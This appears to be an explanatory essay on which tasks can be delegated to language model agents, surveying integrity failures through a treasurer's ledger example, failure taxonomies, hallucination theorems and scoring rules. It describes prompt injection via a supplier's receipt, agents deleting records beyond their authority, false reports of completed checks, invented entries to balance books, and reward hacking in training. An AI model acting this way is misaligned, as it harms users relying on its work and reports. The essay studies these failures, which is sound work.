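# Which tasks can safely be delegated to large language model systems, given their integrity failures

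## What integrity failures are and how they are classified

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Software companies now connect these models to files, email accounts, web browsers and databases, so that people can give them tasks as well as questions. Delegation means giving a system a task without checking each step. It is useful for the same reason as employing a bookkeeper, and it carries the same risk, because the person delegating has to rely on the finished work and on the report that comes with it.

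The treasurer of a small non-profit that keeps its accounts in one long text file might ask a language model system to split the ledger into separate files by expense category, and later to merge them back into one file in date order. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) includes this task in its document-editing benchmark, DELEGATE-52, using the real ledger of a non-profit called Hack Club.

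The job can go wrong in at least four ways. First, the system may change a payment of $1,480 to $1,840 during the merge. Second, a supplier's receipt in the folder may contain an instruction for any AI that reads it to change the supplier's bank details, and the system may follow it. This is prompt injection, in which a model treats text in a web page, email or file as an instruction although its user did not give it. Third, the system may find two reimbursements that look like duplicates and delete one, although the treasurer never asked it to. Fourth, it may report that the totals before and after the merge agree without having added them up. None of these failures produces an error message, and the output can look normal, with files that open, dates in order and a confident closing note.

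### Integrity and silent error

*Identifying and Protecting Assets Against Ransomware and Other Destructive Events* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the usual three pillars of information security. Confidentiality means keeping information from people who have no right to it. Availability means that systems and data are there when users need them. NIST's glossary entry *integrity* defines the third as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". If someone improperly alters a treasurer's ledger, the ledger may still be private and available, but it has lost its integrity.

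Accounting shaped the idea of integrity early on. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) argued that military criteria dealt with the disclosure of secrets, while a business controlling its own assets should worry first about the integrity of its data. Lecture notes on the paper from Purdue University describe one of its remedies, the well-formed transaction, which lets users change data only in constrained ways that preserve its integrity. Double-entry bookkeeping is an example, since every payment appears in two accounts and an error in one unbalances the books. A language model that rewrites a ledger as free text is not constrained in this way. Balancing the books also catches only some errors, since they still balance if someone moves a train fare from travel to food.

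*AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer, Schneier on Security, 2025) divides integrity into four areas: input, processing, storage and context. Context integrity means that information flows only where the norms of its setting allow. The article places prompt injection under input, and the garbled payment would come under processing. The deleted reimbursement and the false statement about the totals don't fit this scheme well, because it was built for data and the fault in both cases lies in what the system did or told its user.

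The definition has to be wider for language model systems. An integrity failure is an output, record, action or report that departs from what the source, the instruction or the authorisation warrants, with no signal that it has done so. It need not cause harm. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant whose job is to suggest which emails to delete, but which deletes a few worthless promotions itself. The user loses nothing of value, but the assistant has still exceeded its authority. An error that the system signals is not an integrity failure. If the system stops and reports that it could not read the March receipts, for example, the treasurer knows where to look.

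A silent error is one that nothing in the output reveals. To find one wrong amount in a ledger of 2,000 lines, the treasurer has to compare all 2,000 with the original, unless there is a quick test that would find it. A system that gets 99.95% of lines right without flagging the rest can therefore save less work than one that gets 95% right and reliably flags the other 5%. Laban and colleagues add that people who delegate may lack the time or expertise to review the changes at all, in which case the error ends up in the annual accounts.

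### Models, agents and harnesses

*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) starts from the fact that a language model, by itself, takes text as input and produces text as output. It processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model computes a probability for every possible next token based on all the tokens so far. The software picks one, usually among the most probable, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

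A model that edits a ledger without tools therefore rewrites the whole ledger, as the models in Laban and colleagues' main experiment did. It generates the figure $1,480 instead of copying it as a text editor would, and the figure comes out right because training has made it far more probable at that point than any other. The model also receives the treasurer's request and the supplier's receipt as a single sequence of tokens.

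An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, permissions and checks. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes a loop in which the system receives a prompt, calls the model, executes an action, observes the result and repeats. The model has no direct access to files. To read a ledger, for example, it outputs text that names a tool and the file. The harness interprets this text as a request, opens the file and adds the contents to the model's next input. Both the model and the harness can introduce errors in this process.

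Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight components: planning, memory, tools, standing written instructions, the sandbox, permissions, verification and logging, and retries and timeouts. They separate the sandbox from permissions because each can fail while the other holds. The sandbox sets hard limits on what the agent's code can reach, and permissions determine which actions within those limits need the user's approval. An agent that can reach only the accounts folder can still delete the original ledger inside it, which is a permission failure even though the sandbox held. A written instruction never to delete originals cannot enforce that rule, because the model receives it only as more text.

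The harness also changes how well the same model performs. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of mobile programming on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. This is weak evidence, because the difference is one success against six on 50 tasks and the comparison did not equalise computing effort. In a better-controlled comparison, with the model and tasks held fixed, one package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. Model and harness are not fully separable, though, because developers now train some models using a particular harness.

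### Curing the model and containing the failure

A failure is structural if no improvement in training or testing would remove it from the same kind of model. It is incidental if it comes from a particular way of training, testing or deploying a model, so that changing this removes it. An error that every model built on next-token prediction makes counts as structural here, even if a quite different design might avoid it. Customers of today's systems cannot expect new versions of the same kind of model to fix such an error.

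People often confuse whether a model can be cured of a failure with whether the system around it can block the failure or catch it before it does harm. A failure that can't be cured may still be safe to live with. Suppose that no training will ever bring the rate of garbled amounts to zero. A short program that totals every account before and after the merge would still catch most of them, so the treasurer could delegate the merge fairly calmly. A curable failure, meanwhile, may be dangerous until it is fixed. Suppose that false reports of completion come entirely from the way developers grade their models, and that better grading would end them. Until some developer introduces it, a treasurer whose harness keeps no log of which tools ran has no protection.

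*Integrity and Semantic Drift in Large Language Model Systems*, a self-published paper, is an example of the mix-up. It usefully defines integrity as the preservation of declared meanings, rules and boundaries of authority unless someone with authority explicitly changes them. It then calls drift in meaning "a structural precursor to integrity failure". But a scope note limits the claim to platforms as their makers currently build and deploy them, and several of the proposed remedies, such as external records and human-governed authority, are outside the model. These points support containing the model, but they leave open whether better training could fix it.

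### What users report: MANDATE

The most detailed list of what goes wrong when people delegate tasks comes from their own complaints. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), researchers at Georgia Tech and Microsoft, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dating from January 2025 to June 2026. They screened posts until they had 120 that described a failure, and built a first set of categories from those. They then used a language model to search samples of up to a tenth of the corpus for kinds of failure they had missed, and reviewed its suggestions by hand. This added six categories, for a total of 23 in seven groups. The taxonomy is called MANDATE, after the names of the groups.

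A language model classifier then labelled the whole corpus. It found 6,623 failure instances in 4,367 posts, under 3% of the total. Two of the researchers labelled 95 posts to check it. Averaged over the categories, 95% of the classifier's labels were right, but it found only about two thirds of the failures. The counts are therefore more likely too low than too high.

| Group | Share of instances | Largest category in the group | How it might look in the ledger task |
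|---|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%) | The agent sorts the same file over and over for an hour |
| Adherence failure | 26.8% | Breaking an explicit instruction (13.0%) | It edits straight away, against an order to ask first |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | False account of its own actions (10.3%) | It reports totals that it never computed |
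| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | Work outside the task (7.5%) | It deletes a reimbursement that looks like a duplicate |
| Social norm violation | 6.8% | More certainty than the evidence allows (3.6%) | It presents a guessed category as settled |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Single category | It sends claimants' names to an outside service |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Single category | It makes the books balance by inventing an entry |

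Two other large categories are departing from the agreed course of work (11.5%, under adherence) and using far more time or money than the job warrants (9.1%, under termination and resources).

Much of this is not integrity failure in the sense defined above. An agent that sorts the same file for an hour wastes money, but the treasurer eventually notices. Mittal and colleagues also left out complaints that a model was simply not good enough at the task, because they wanted to study conduct. Their list has no separate category for garbling a payment or for obeying instructions in a stranger's text, so two of the four ways the ledger job can fail are missing or, at best, scattered across other headings.

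Part of that may be due to how the data were collected. People post about failures they noticed and were annoyed by. Mittal and colleagues acknowledge that self-selected posts probably over-represent striking failures and miss subtle ones, and that programmers dominate the communities they sampled. They used Reddit to find out which kinds of failure exist, and explicitly not to estimate how common each kind is. The 10.3% for false accounts of actions is a share of complaints, not of delegated jobs.

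To get closer to real frequencies, the researchers surveyed 73 experienced users. When first asked to recall a failure, only 36 described a specific one, and their examples covered 14 of the 23 categories. Each participant then read short scenarios for five categories and said whether the same thing had happened to them. This time, at least one participant reported experiencing each category. The resulting ranking had almost no relation to the Reddit ranking (a rank correlation of 0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). For example, giving in to the user against the evidence makes up 1.4% of the Reddit instances, but 15 of the 17 people who rated it had experienced it.

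The same participants rated how serious each category was and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to expect the more serious failures to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing. They rated bypassing a security control the most serious, at 4.24 on a five-point scale. The exact figures deserve little weight because only 14 to 17 people rated each category, most of them worked in software or research, and they were judging written scenarios.

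Like the posts, the survey misses failures that people did not notice. Only 4 of 17 raters reported encountering deceptive optimisation, which could mean that it is rare or that it usually succeeds in deceiving people. Measuring silent errors requires a task with a known right answer, such as the ledger job, where splitting a ledger and then merging it should reproduce the original.

### Sorting by stage and by cause

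MANDATE classifies failures by symptom, meaning what the user saw. An earlier scheme, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), classifies them by stage. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a study of systems in which several language model agents divide a job among themselves. They worked with six expert annotators to develop MAST from the records of seven such systems on more than 200 tasks. It has 14 failure modes in three categories: faults in how the designers specified the system, misalignment between agents while they work, and faulty checking of the result.

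The systems of early 2025 are old now, but the scheme is still in use, and its strength is that designers can use the stage of a failure to see where a check could go. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), which counts 1,642 records in the MAST collection, matches the three categories to the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the test for whether the joint work is complete. If one agent sorts the treasurer's expenses and another merges them, the first can misfile a train fare and pass the error to the second at the handoff. The same paper warns that components can each work as designed and still fail in combination, so checking every part does not replace checking the whole.

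Classifying a failure by stage does not identify its cause. Cemri and colleagues note that the same surface behaviour can have different causes. They also got better results by redesigning the system around an unchanged model, so at least some of the failures they catalogued were incidental. Later uses of MAST make its labels look even less reliable. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies them to investigations run by three newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, the label for wrongly approving faulty output appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, which makes it a useful warning sign. With GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 94% of failed runs but also in 50% of successful ones.

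*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and keep their own private records, and compares their failures with the MAST list. Some MAST modes, such as losing the conversation history, presuppose a shared process and do not arise in that setting. Those labels therefore describe how the system is arranged at least as much as they describe the model. Other modes change meaning, because the same act can be faithful service to one person and a failure towards another.

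Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, come closest to classifying failures by cause. They sampled 385 faults from the public bug records of 40 agent software projects and coded each fault's type, symptom and root cause separately. The most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28.0%) and changes in other software that the project relied on (21.9%). Both are ordinary engineering problems that arise when a model's variable output goes to programs that require an exact format. Shah and colleagues also found that weak error handling and sparse logs hide the origin of many faults. They drew their sample from closed bug reports and accepted code changes because these document the repair. The sample will therefore contain few faults that nobody can repair, which makes it weak evidence that agent failures are mostly incidental.

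Symptoms are an even worse guide, because the same symptom can have different causes. The model may have falsely stated that the totals agree because jobs like this usually end with such a sentence, because training rewarded confident reports of success, or because the harness dropped the adding tool's error message before the model could read it. The treasurer sees the same sentence in each case, and MANDATE assigns it the same category, execution misrepresentation.

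Trends in complaints do not settle whether better training is removing adherence failures either. These failures fell from 31.4% to 20.7% of reported instances over the 18 months that Mittal and colleagues covered. But complaints about agents that run on or waste resources grew over the same period, possibly because users had begun to hand over bigger jobs, and that growth would lower the share of adherence failures even if their number stayed the same.

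To tell the causes apart, researchers have to change the harness while keeping the same model, or change the training while keeping the same design, and see whether the false totals persist. A failure that disappears was incidental. One that has survived every change so far may be structural, but the next training method might still remove it. To establish that it is structural, someone has to show from the way these models work that no training method could remove it.

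## The view that the failures follow from how language models work

Three arguments support the view that integrity failures follow from how language models work. The first is based on how a model processes its input, the second on the statistics of learning facts from text, and the third on the limits of computation. They cover different failures, so one can be wrong without weakening the others. None of them applies directly to agents that overstep their task or misreport what they did.

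### One stream for instructions and data

US Air Force Colonel John Boyd described a fighter pilot's decisions as a loop: observe, orient, decide, act. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Raghavan and Schneier, Schneier on Security, 2025) applies the idea to AI agents, whose observations include web pages, emails and files written by strangers. The model receives this text and the user's request as a single sequence of tokens, with nothing to mark which tokens carry authority. Raghavan and Schneier call this vulnerability "the feature working correctly" because the model is meant to follow instructions in ordinary language, and it uses the same ability when it follows an instruction in a supplier's receipt.

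They consider the obvious repairs and reject each one. If the harness puts markers around outside text, an attacker can include the same markers. If the model ranks some instructions above others, an attacker can claim the higher rank for their own text. Adding a second model gives the attacker a second target. From this they derive a trilemma, in which an agent can be at most two of fast, smart and secure. A fast and smart agent has no time to verify its inputs. A smart and secure agent checks everything slowly, because AI can't be trusted with the checking. A secure and fast agent must have deliberately limited abilities.

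Some of these steps have much better support than others. Today's models do process their input as a single token stream, and the point about markers follows from this, since a marker is only more text. But the claim that no filter can stop malicious instructions without also rejecting legitimate ones rests on an analogy with autoimmune disease, without proof or measurement. The trilemma also assumes that any fast checker would itself be a corruptible model, which is false for some tasks. The short program that compares the ledger's totals, for example, is fast and does not follow instructions written in receipts.

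The same two writers took a more cautious position a few months later, and it is easier to defend. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) calls prompt injection unsolvable, but concedes in the next paragraph that scientists do not know how much of the problem is inherent and how much comes from poor training. It adds "probably" to the trilemma, and it classes overconfidence and eagerness to please as training choices.

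Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn the argument into a theorem. Their security standard is that two outside texts with the same meaning should lead to the same decision about refusing a request or calling a tool, however someone has encoded them. Real models already break this standard, because attackers have found strings of meaningless characters that turn a refusal into compliance. To show that no training can guarantee it, Pant and colleagues ask how well anyone could tell from a model's internal state whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted pieces are equally common, the best possible guess is wrong with probability

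½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical internal states and 1 if their states never overlap. With a TV of 0.98, the best guess is wrong 1% of the time.

Overlap is certain for single words, because "write" enters the model as the same list of numbers whether it comes from the treasurer or from the receipt. But the model then transforms those numbers layer by layer, using each word's position and surroundings, and the decision to call a tool depends on the later layers. Pant and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that the states overlap there. They add, correctly, that finite training can't certify correct behaviour over infinitely many encodings. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that a model will fail, and the theorem rules out only perfect prevention.

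It also exempts several designs by name. A model could process trusted and untrusted text in separate networks, block untrusted text from reaching the parts that make decisions, or leave decisions about tools to an ordinary program outside the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists similar designs as research directions and agrees that markers and role labels don't create a hard boundary. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and Hu, 2025) works outside the model, converting untrusted text into restricted data types. An amount from a receipt could then reach the agent as a bare number, which can't contain an instruction.

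Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection with the buffer overflow, an attack in which a computer that keeps programs and data in the same memory runs an attacker's data as code. To contain it, engineers needed about three decades of layered defences and eventually programming languages that rule it out. If the comparison holds, it supports trying to contain prompt injection at least as much as it supports giving up.

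In *The Price of Intelligence* (2024), Russinovich, Salem and colleagues at Microsoft argue more broadly that three behaviours are inherent in these models: hallucination, or made-up or false content; prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions planted in outside data; and jailbreaks, in which a user's own prompt gets the model to break its rules. They attribute all three to the models being probabilistic. A model might recall a fact correctly in only 99% of runs, or for only 99% of the ways of asking. Training a model to ignore planted instructions has the same weakness, because it generalises imperfectly beyond the training examples.

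Their emphasis is almost the reverse of Raghavan and Schneier's. They are surest that hallucination and jailbreaks are inherent to language models, and less sure about prompt injection, which they trace to the way current designs mix instructions with data. They also call the whole problem "significant but surmountable", since organisations have always had to build dependable processes out of fallible people. Their article includes a reference supplied by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a paper that does not exist, with a link to an unrelated paper on astrophysics. They printed it with a warning, without which it would have looked like every other entry in the list.

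### Facts that appear only once

Russinovich and colleagues partly blame writing one token at a time, since a model that has begun its answer with a wrong "No" may go on to justify it. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) argue on statistical grounds that the trouble starts with prediction itself. They point out that any probability distribution over whole documents can be rewritten as a series of next-token probabilities, so writing one token at a time makes no statistical difference.

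Developers first train a model to predict a huge body of text, which is called pretraining. A good predictor is calibrated. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, for example, it rains about 30% of the time. Kalai and Vempala extend this idea to statements. The statements a calibrated model produces with a given probability occur, on average, with the same probability in the kind of text it learned from.

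Some facts can't be predicted by any rule, such as what a named person had for lunch last Tuesday and where. If a fifth of the lunches in the training text appear there exactly once, then by the Good–Turing estimate, a classic statistical result, about a fifth of the lunches in fresh text from the same source will be new. About a fifth of a calibrated model's output must therefore be lunches that aren't in its training text. The model has no information to separate the unseen lunches that happened from the far larger number that didn't, so nearly all of that fifth will be false.

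Kalai and Vempala's bound makes this exact. With probability of at least 99%,

h ≥ m − c − 300 × (t/f) − 7/√n

Here h is the share of the model's statements of this kind that are false, and n is the number of training documents, each with at most one such fact. The term m is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n, c is the model's miscalibration, and t/f is the ratio of true facts to possible false ones. With a million documents, 200,000 facts that appear once, a miscalibration of 0.01 and 100,000 possible falsehoods for every truth, the lower bound on h is 0.20 − 0.01 − 0.003 − 0.007 = 0.18. At least 18% of the model's statements about lunches are therefore false, even though every statement in its training data was true.

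The calculation assumes that documents are independent and that all unseen facts are equally likely to be true, though Kalai and Vempala also prove weaker versions that relax the second assumption. They also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is at most m, which shows that the bound can't be raised much in general. More data may not help, because in many collections the share of items that appear only once stays steady as the collection grows.

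The bound also covers only some kinds of facts. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to fail on facts that follow rules, such as 572 being less than 120,523, or on facts that appear repeatedly in its training text. The titles of most published articles appear in several places, so the invented reference in *The Price of Intelligence* probably has another cause, perhaps that a model of limited size can't store every title.

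Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, generalise the result by linking the writing of true statements to the easier job of recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid answers and half are wrong ones, drawn evenly from all w plausible wrong answers. Use the model as the judge, and count an answer as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/w. Each wrong answer makes up 1/(2w) of the test. If the judge accepts it, the model itself produces that answer with a probability of more than 1/w, which is over twice as much. Valid answers that the judge rejects count too, because a calibrated model must put a matching amount of probability on answers below the threshold, and most of it lands on wrong ones. The result is

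e ≥ 2j − v/w − δ

where e is the rate at which the model generates errors, j the rate at which the judge is mistaken, v the number of valid answers and δ a measure of miscalibration at that one threshold. In the version for questions, a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". If the judge is mistaken 10% of the time and δ is 0.02, the model gives a wrong date at least 17% of the time.

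This version covers questions and admissions of ignorance, which the earlier one left out, and it reproduces the earlier rule that if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data, a newly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It also covers errors with other causes, some of which can be fixed. In ten attempts at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, answered 2 or 3. Its sibling DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, reliably found the one D, so this error is not inherent to language models.

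Kalai and Vempala warn that their bound does not make hallucination inevitable, and Kalai and colleagues say it is inevitable only for base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining. People often conclude from both papers that it is inevitable in general. A program that answered from a database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, but it would be badly miscalibrated as a model of human text. In the lunch example, if c rises from 0.01 to 0.2, the bound drops below zero and no longer implies any errors. Post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant, makes this kind of trade. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

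However, abstaining can also rule out valid output. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. Looking things up helps with facts the model never learned, but a search may find nothing, and it doesn't prevent miscounting. The statistical argument therefore implies that fabrication is built into a base model, while whether the finished product fabricates depends on its developers. Kalai and colleagues think hallucination survives post-training mainly because most tests give no credit for "I don't know".

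### Problems too hard to compute

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a more sweeping conclusion with a method that Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to compare infinite sets. They define a hallucination as any difference between a model's output and the correct output, which a function f fixes for every input. They number the possible inputs and the models, counting each stage of training as a separate model. They then choose f so that its answer to input 1 differs from model 1's answer, its answer to input 2 differs from model 2's, and so on, which makes every model on the list wrong at least once. If f's answer to each input must differ from the answers of all the models up to that number, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

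The proof assumes only that a computer can run the model. It therefore applies equally to spreadsheets, which treasurers use even though a spreadsheet also gives infinitely many wrong answers about some function built to contradict it. Xu and colleagues concede that the theorem does not apply once a model can draw on a search engine, a database or other outside knowledge of the right answers. A model can also decline any number of questions without contradicting the theorem, which covers only the answers the model gives.

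Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that a model can be wrong on infinitely many inputs without being wrong often. Suppose someone draws a whole number at random, getting 1 with probability a half, 2 with probability a quarter, and so on. Infinitely many numbers are larger than 20, but the chance of drawing one of them is about one in a million. Suzuki and colleagues prove that the probability of meeting an input the model gets wrong can likewise be made as small as anyone likes, given enough good training data.

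The proof needs only a program that memorises every question and answer it sees. Very long questions are rare and short ones are finite in number, so with enough examples nearly every question that comes up is already in memory. In practice this would take far too many examples to collect, because the number needed grows with the number of possible messages, and there are about 10⁴³ messages of 30 characters in lower-case letters and spaces alone. The examples must also be correct and drawn from the same mix of questions that users will ask. Suzuki and colleagues use this program only to show that if real models often hallucinate, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, because Cantor's method can't explain it.

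A different argument is based on the number of operations a model can perform. According to Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, a model that reads N tokens performs about N² × d operations, however difficult the question is, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. One small Llama model always used about 109 billion operations on a 17-token input, whether the user wanted an explanation of renewable energy or the solution to an equation. Sikka and Sikka argue that if a task needs more operations than the model performs, the model cannot have carried it out, and any answer it gives is a hallucination, even if it happens to be right.

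Their theorem puts the limit at tasks whose number of steps grows at least as fast as the cube of their size n. Their example, multiplying two n-by-n matrices, is a poor one because writing out the matrices takes at least 2n² tokens. N² is therefore at least 4n⁴, which is more than the n³ steps the textbook method needs. The model may still get the product wrong, but not because it has too few operations.

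A larger gap is that the count covers only one pass through the model, and a model makes a new pass for every token it writes. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, so they can spread a long calculation over thousands of passes. Sikka and Sikka reply that each pass is still limited and that the token limit is too small for many hard tasks, but they offer this as intuition and leave the analysis for later. The point about the token limit is fair for problems where the computation needed grows very quickly with size, though ordinary computers can't solve large versions of those either. An agent also doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself, since it can write a short program for the harness to run. Sikka and Sikka accept that composite systems can do more than a single model.

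They also claim that one agent cannot in general check another's work, because checking is often harder than doing the work. Their example is a salesman's route through 20 cities. Without shortcuts, confirming that it is the shortest possible means comparing it with about 10¹⁷ alternatives. But much office work is easier to check than to do. Sorting 2,000 ledger entries by date takes roughly 22,000 comparisons, while confirming that they are in order takes 1,999.

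Even a real limit on what a model can do does not determine whether the model admits it. No system can decrypt a well-encrypted message without the key, and Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as a valid answer to such a request. The model commits an integrity failure only if it makes up a message and presents it as the real one.

### From possible errors to error rates

Very little of this theory concerns how often a system will fail, which a person needs to know when deciding whether to delegate a task. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies error rates in an abstract setting where an algorithm sees examples from an unknown language and has to produce more of it. In that setting, some collections of languages require a higher error rate than others, and for certain collections an adversary can keep any algorithm from ever producing a correct string. The rate therefore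 depends heavily on what the system has to generate, but nobody has worked out what rate a ledger or a contract would require.

Kalai and Vempala's bound contains a rate, but applying it to a commercial product would require knowing what share of facts appear only once in the training data and how well calibrated the model is at the level of meaning. They say this calibration is impractical to compute for many models. The bound also concerns facts recalled from training, whereas when the treasurer's system changes $1,480 to $1,840, the right figure is in the file it was given. Kalai and Vempala find no clear statistical argument that such errors must occur, because comparing the output with the source can filter them out. The 2025 inequality extends to these errors, but its minimum depends on how often the model misjudges a copied figure, and that rate could be close to zero for plain copying.

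Measured hallucination rates vary far more than one would expect from any of these theorems. Russinovich and colleagues reported rates from 2% on short summaries to 50% on complex tasks in fields such as law and medicine. These figures are from 2024 and the models are long out of date, but the 25-fold spread shows that calling hallucination inevitable does little to predict how often it will happen in a particular job.

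A low failure rate is least reassuring for prompt injection. Suzuki and colleagues' result assumes that inputs arrive at random from a fixed mix, but an attacker chooses them. If one wording in a million gets past a model, the treasurer has little to fear from ordinary receipts but more to fear from a supplier who can keep trying wordings until one works.

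## The view that training and grading cause the failures

The lower bounds on fabrication apply to base models, which people don't use for delegated work such as bookkeeping. Two camps attribute integrity failures to later stages, when developers score the model's answers in post-training and compare the finished product with its rivals on public tests. One camp holds that the scoring is badly designed and that better scoring would remove most of the failures. The other holds that every practical grader is imperfect, so training against it teaches a model to produce work that looks right, whether or not it is, and that this may get worse as models become more capable.

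### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. Suppose the treasurer's system has a 20% chance of being right about the year a supplier was founded. A guess earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong scoring, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer, and they call the proof trivial.

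Their remedy is to write a confidence threshold t into each question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error. A test-taker with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. If the question asks for answers only above 75% confidence, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) The 20% guess now earns 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points, so the system does better to abstain. With an 80% chance of being right it would earn 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer.

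Several national exams, including India's JEE, and some earlier tests of hallucination have deducted marks for wrong answers in this way. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the threshold. If it doesn't, the size of the hidden penalty determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores best, and developers will disagree about which penalty is fair. If the threshold is stated, one model can score best at every threshold.

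They also examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade conversations on a ten-point scale, and its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains fabrications. They argue that adding a few hallucination tests would therefore change little, because a model that admits uncertainty would still score worse on all the others. They want penalties built into the tests that developers already compete on, including SWE-bench, which checks repairs to real software.

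The arithmetic clearly shows that guessing can raise a test-taker's score. Whether public tests cause fabrication in a finished product depends on how hard developers train towards those tests. Kalai and colleagues offer a proof and a survey of benchmarks, but no experiment that trains the same model under both scoring rules. Penalising errors also works only if the model has some usable signal of its own uncertainty. A model that miscopies $1,480 as $1,840 may produce the wrong figure with as much confidence as the right one, in which case the penalty would not lead it to stop.

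### Fabrication rates in 2026

One influential scoreboard has since changed in the direction Kalai and colleagues wanted. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis removed three tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding from version 4.0 of its index. The replacements included AA-Omniscience, a set of hard factual questions from technical fields. Its net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so it runs from −100 to 100, and declining to answer carries no penalty. This matches the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues with the confidence threshold set at 50%.

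When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero. In 2026 the top score rose to 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and later to 44, for GPT-6 Astra. The net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so a model's net score and accuracy together show how often it declined to answer. For the two newest models in the table, Artificial Analysis provides enough information to set limits on that rate.

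| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or only partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | At most 21% | At most 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | At most 77% | 4% of the remainder | 96% of the remainder |

The last row uses the company's "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. On that measure, GPT-5.5 scores about 86% and Claude Fable 5.1 about 73%. The newer model fabricated less mainly because it knew more of the answers, and it still usually guessed when it didn't know one.

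Gemini 4 Carbon is better evidence that the failures can be repaired, since it almost always declined when it could not answer correctly. This shows that a current commercial model can avoid guessing, but not that a change in scoring was the reason. A low rate also means little by itself, because a program that declined every question would score 0%. On an earlier leaderboard, the lowest rate was 1%, from a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. The questions are deliberately hard, so none of these figures predicts how often a model will invent something in ordinary office work.

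### How a model learns to exploit its grader

Guessing for marks is a mild case of reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. Reinforcement learning can produce reward hacking without anyone intending it. In this kind of training, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model so that the choices in high-scoring attempts become more likely.

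Suppose a developer trains a model to merge ledgers, with a grader that checks only whether the final total matches the original. In most attempts at a long, messy ledger, the model loses a line and scores zero. In one attempt in a thousand, it loses a line but adds an invented entry that makes up the difference, and it gets full marks. Training makes the model slightly more likely to do this again, so invented entries appear more often in the next round, earn full marks again and become more likely still. On ledgers where honest attempts usually fail, invented entries can become more common than honest attempts. A treasurer who uses the model eventually receives books that balance only because the model made up a payment.

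This can also happen without reinforcement learning. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a program that researchers trained on labelled chest scans to detect pneumonia. It learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Any measure that stands in for the real aim makes this kind of shortcut possible.

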